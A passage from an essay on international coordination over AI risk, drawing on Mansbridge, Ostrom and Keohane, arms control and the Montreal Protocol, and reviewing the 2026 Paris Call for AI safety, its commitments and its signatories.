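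Mansbridge wrote that the international level "has no state", so global problems require new overarching institutions that do a state's work while preserving local knowledge and commitment. Governments could share three of the four roles she gave the state without a world government, by pooling information, providing a place to negotiate and inspecting each other. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small start on pooling information. The fourth role, making a credible threat, is much harder to share.

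*Local Commons and Global Interdependence* (1995), edited by Elinor Ostrom and the international relations scholar Robert Keohane, compares people who share a local resource with governments that share global problems. Neither group can count on a higher authority to enforce its agreements, so the members of each need ways to monitor one another and reasons to keep cooperating.

Arms control shows that enemies can cooperate without a higher authority. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors check. Together they destroyed 2,692 missiles. But the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and nobody could make either country comply. Inspectors would also find it harder to verify what a data centre is computing than to count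 missiles.

Governments can threaten one another through trade. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave countries a reason to join by restricting members' trade in those chemicals with non-members. The obvious equivalent for AI is restricting trade in advanced chips. Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they may slow it down but give it no reason to restrain itself. An offer to relax them in return for inspections would be a conditional threat, but China would gain computing power and might later expel the inspectors. The United States seems even harder to threaten, though the European Union could close its market to American models.

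Governments had produced mostly declarations by November 2026. Leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of frontier AI on 21 September, but France didn't sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later France hosted its own meeting, which produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It says no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is a fairly direct rejection of a single authority.

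The signatories of the Paris Call don't treat voluntary restraint as sufficient either. The full text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This commitment adds little where a country has no such standards. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models under their control and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", but the text sets no deadlines or common limit at which a company must stop. The signatories saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents.

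Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was too weak. She counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting.
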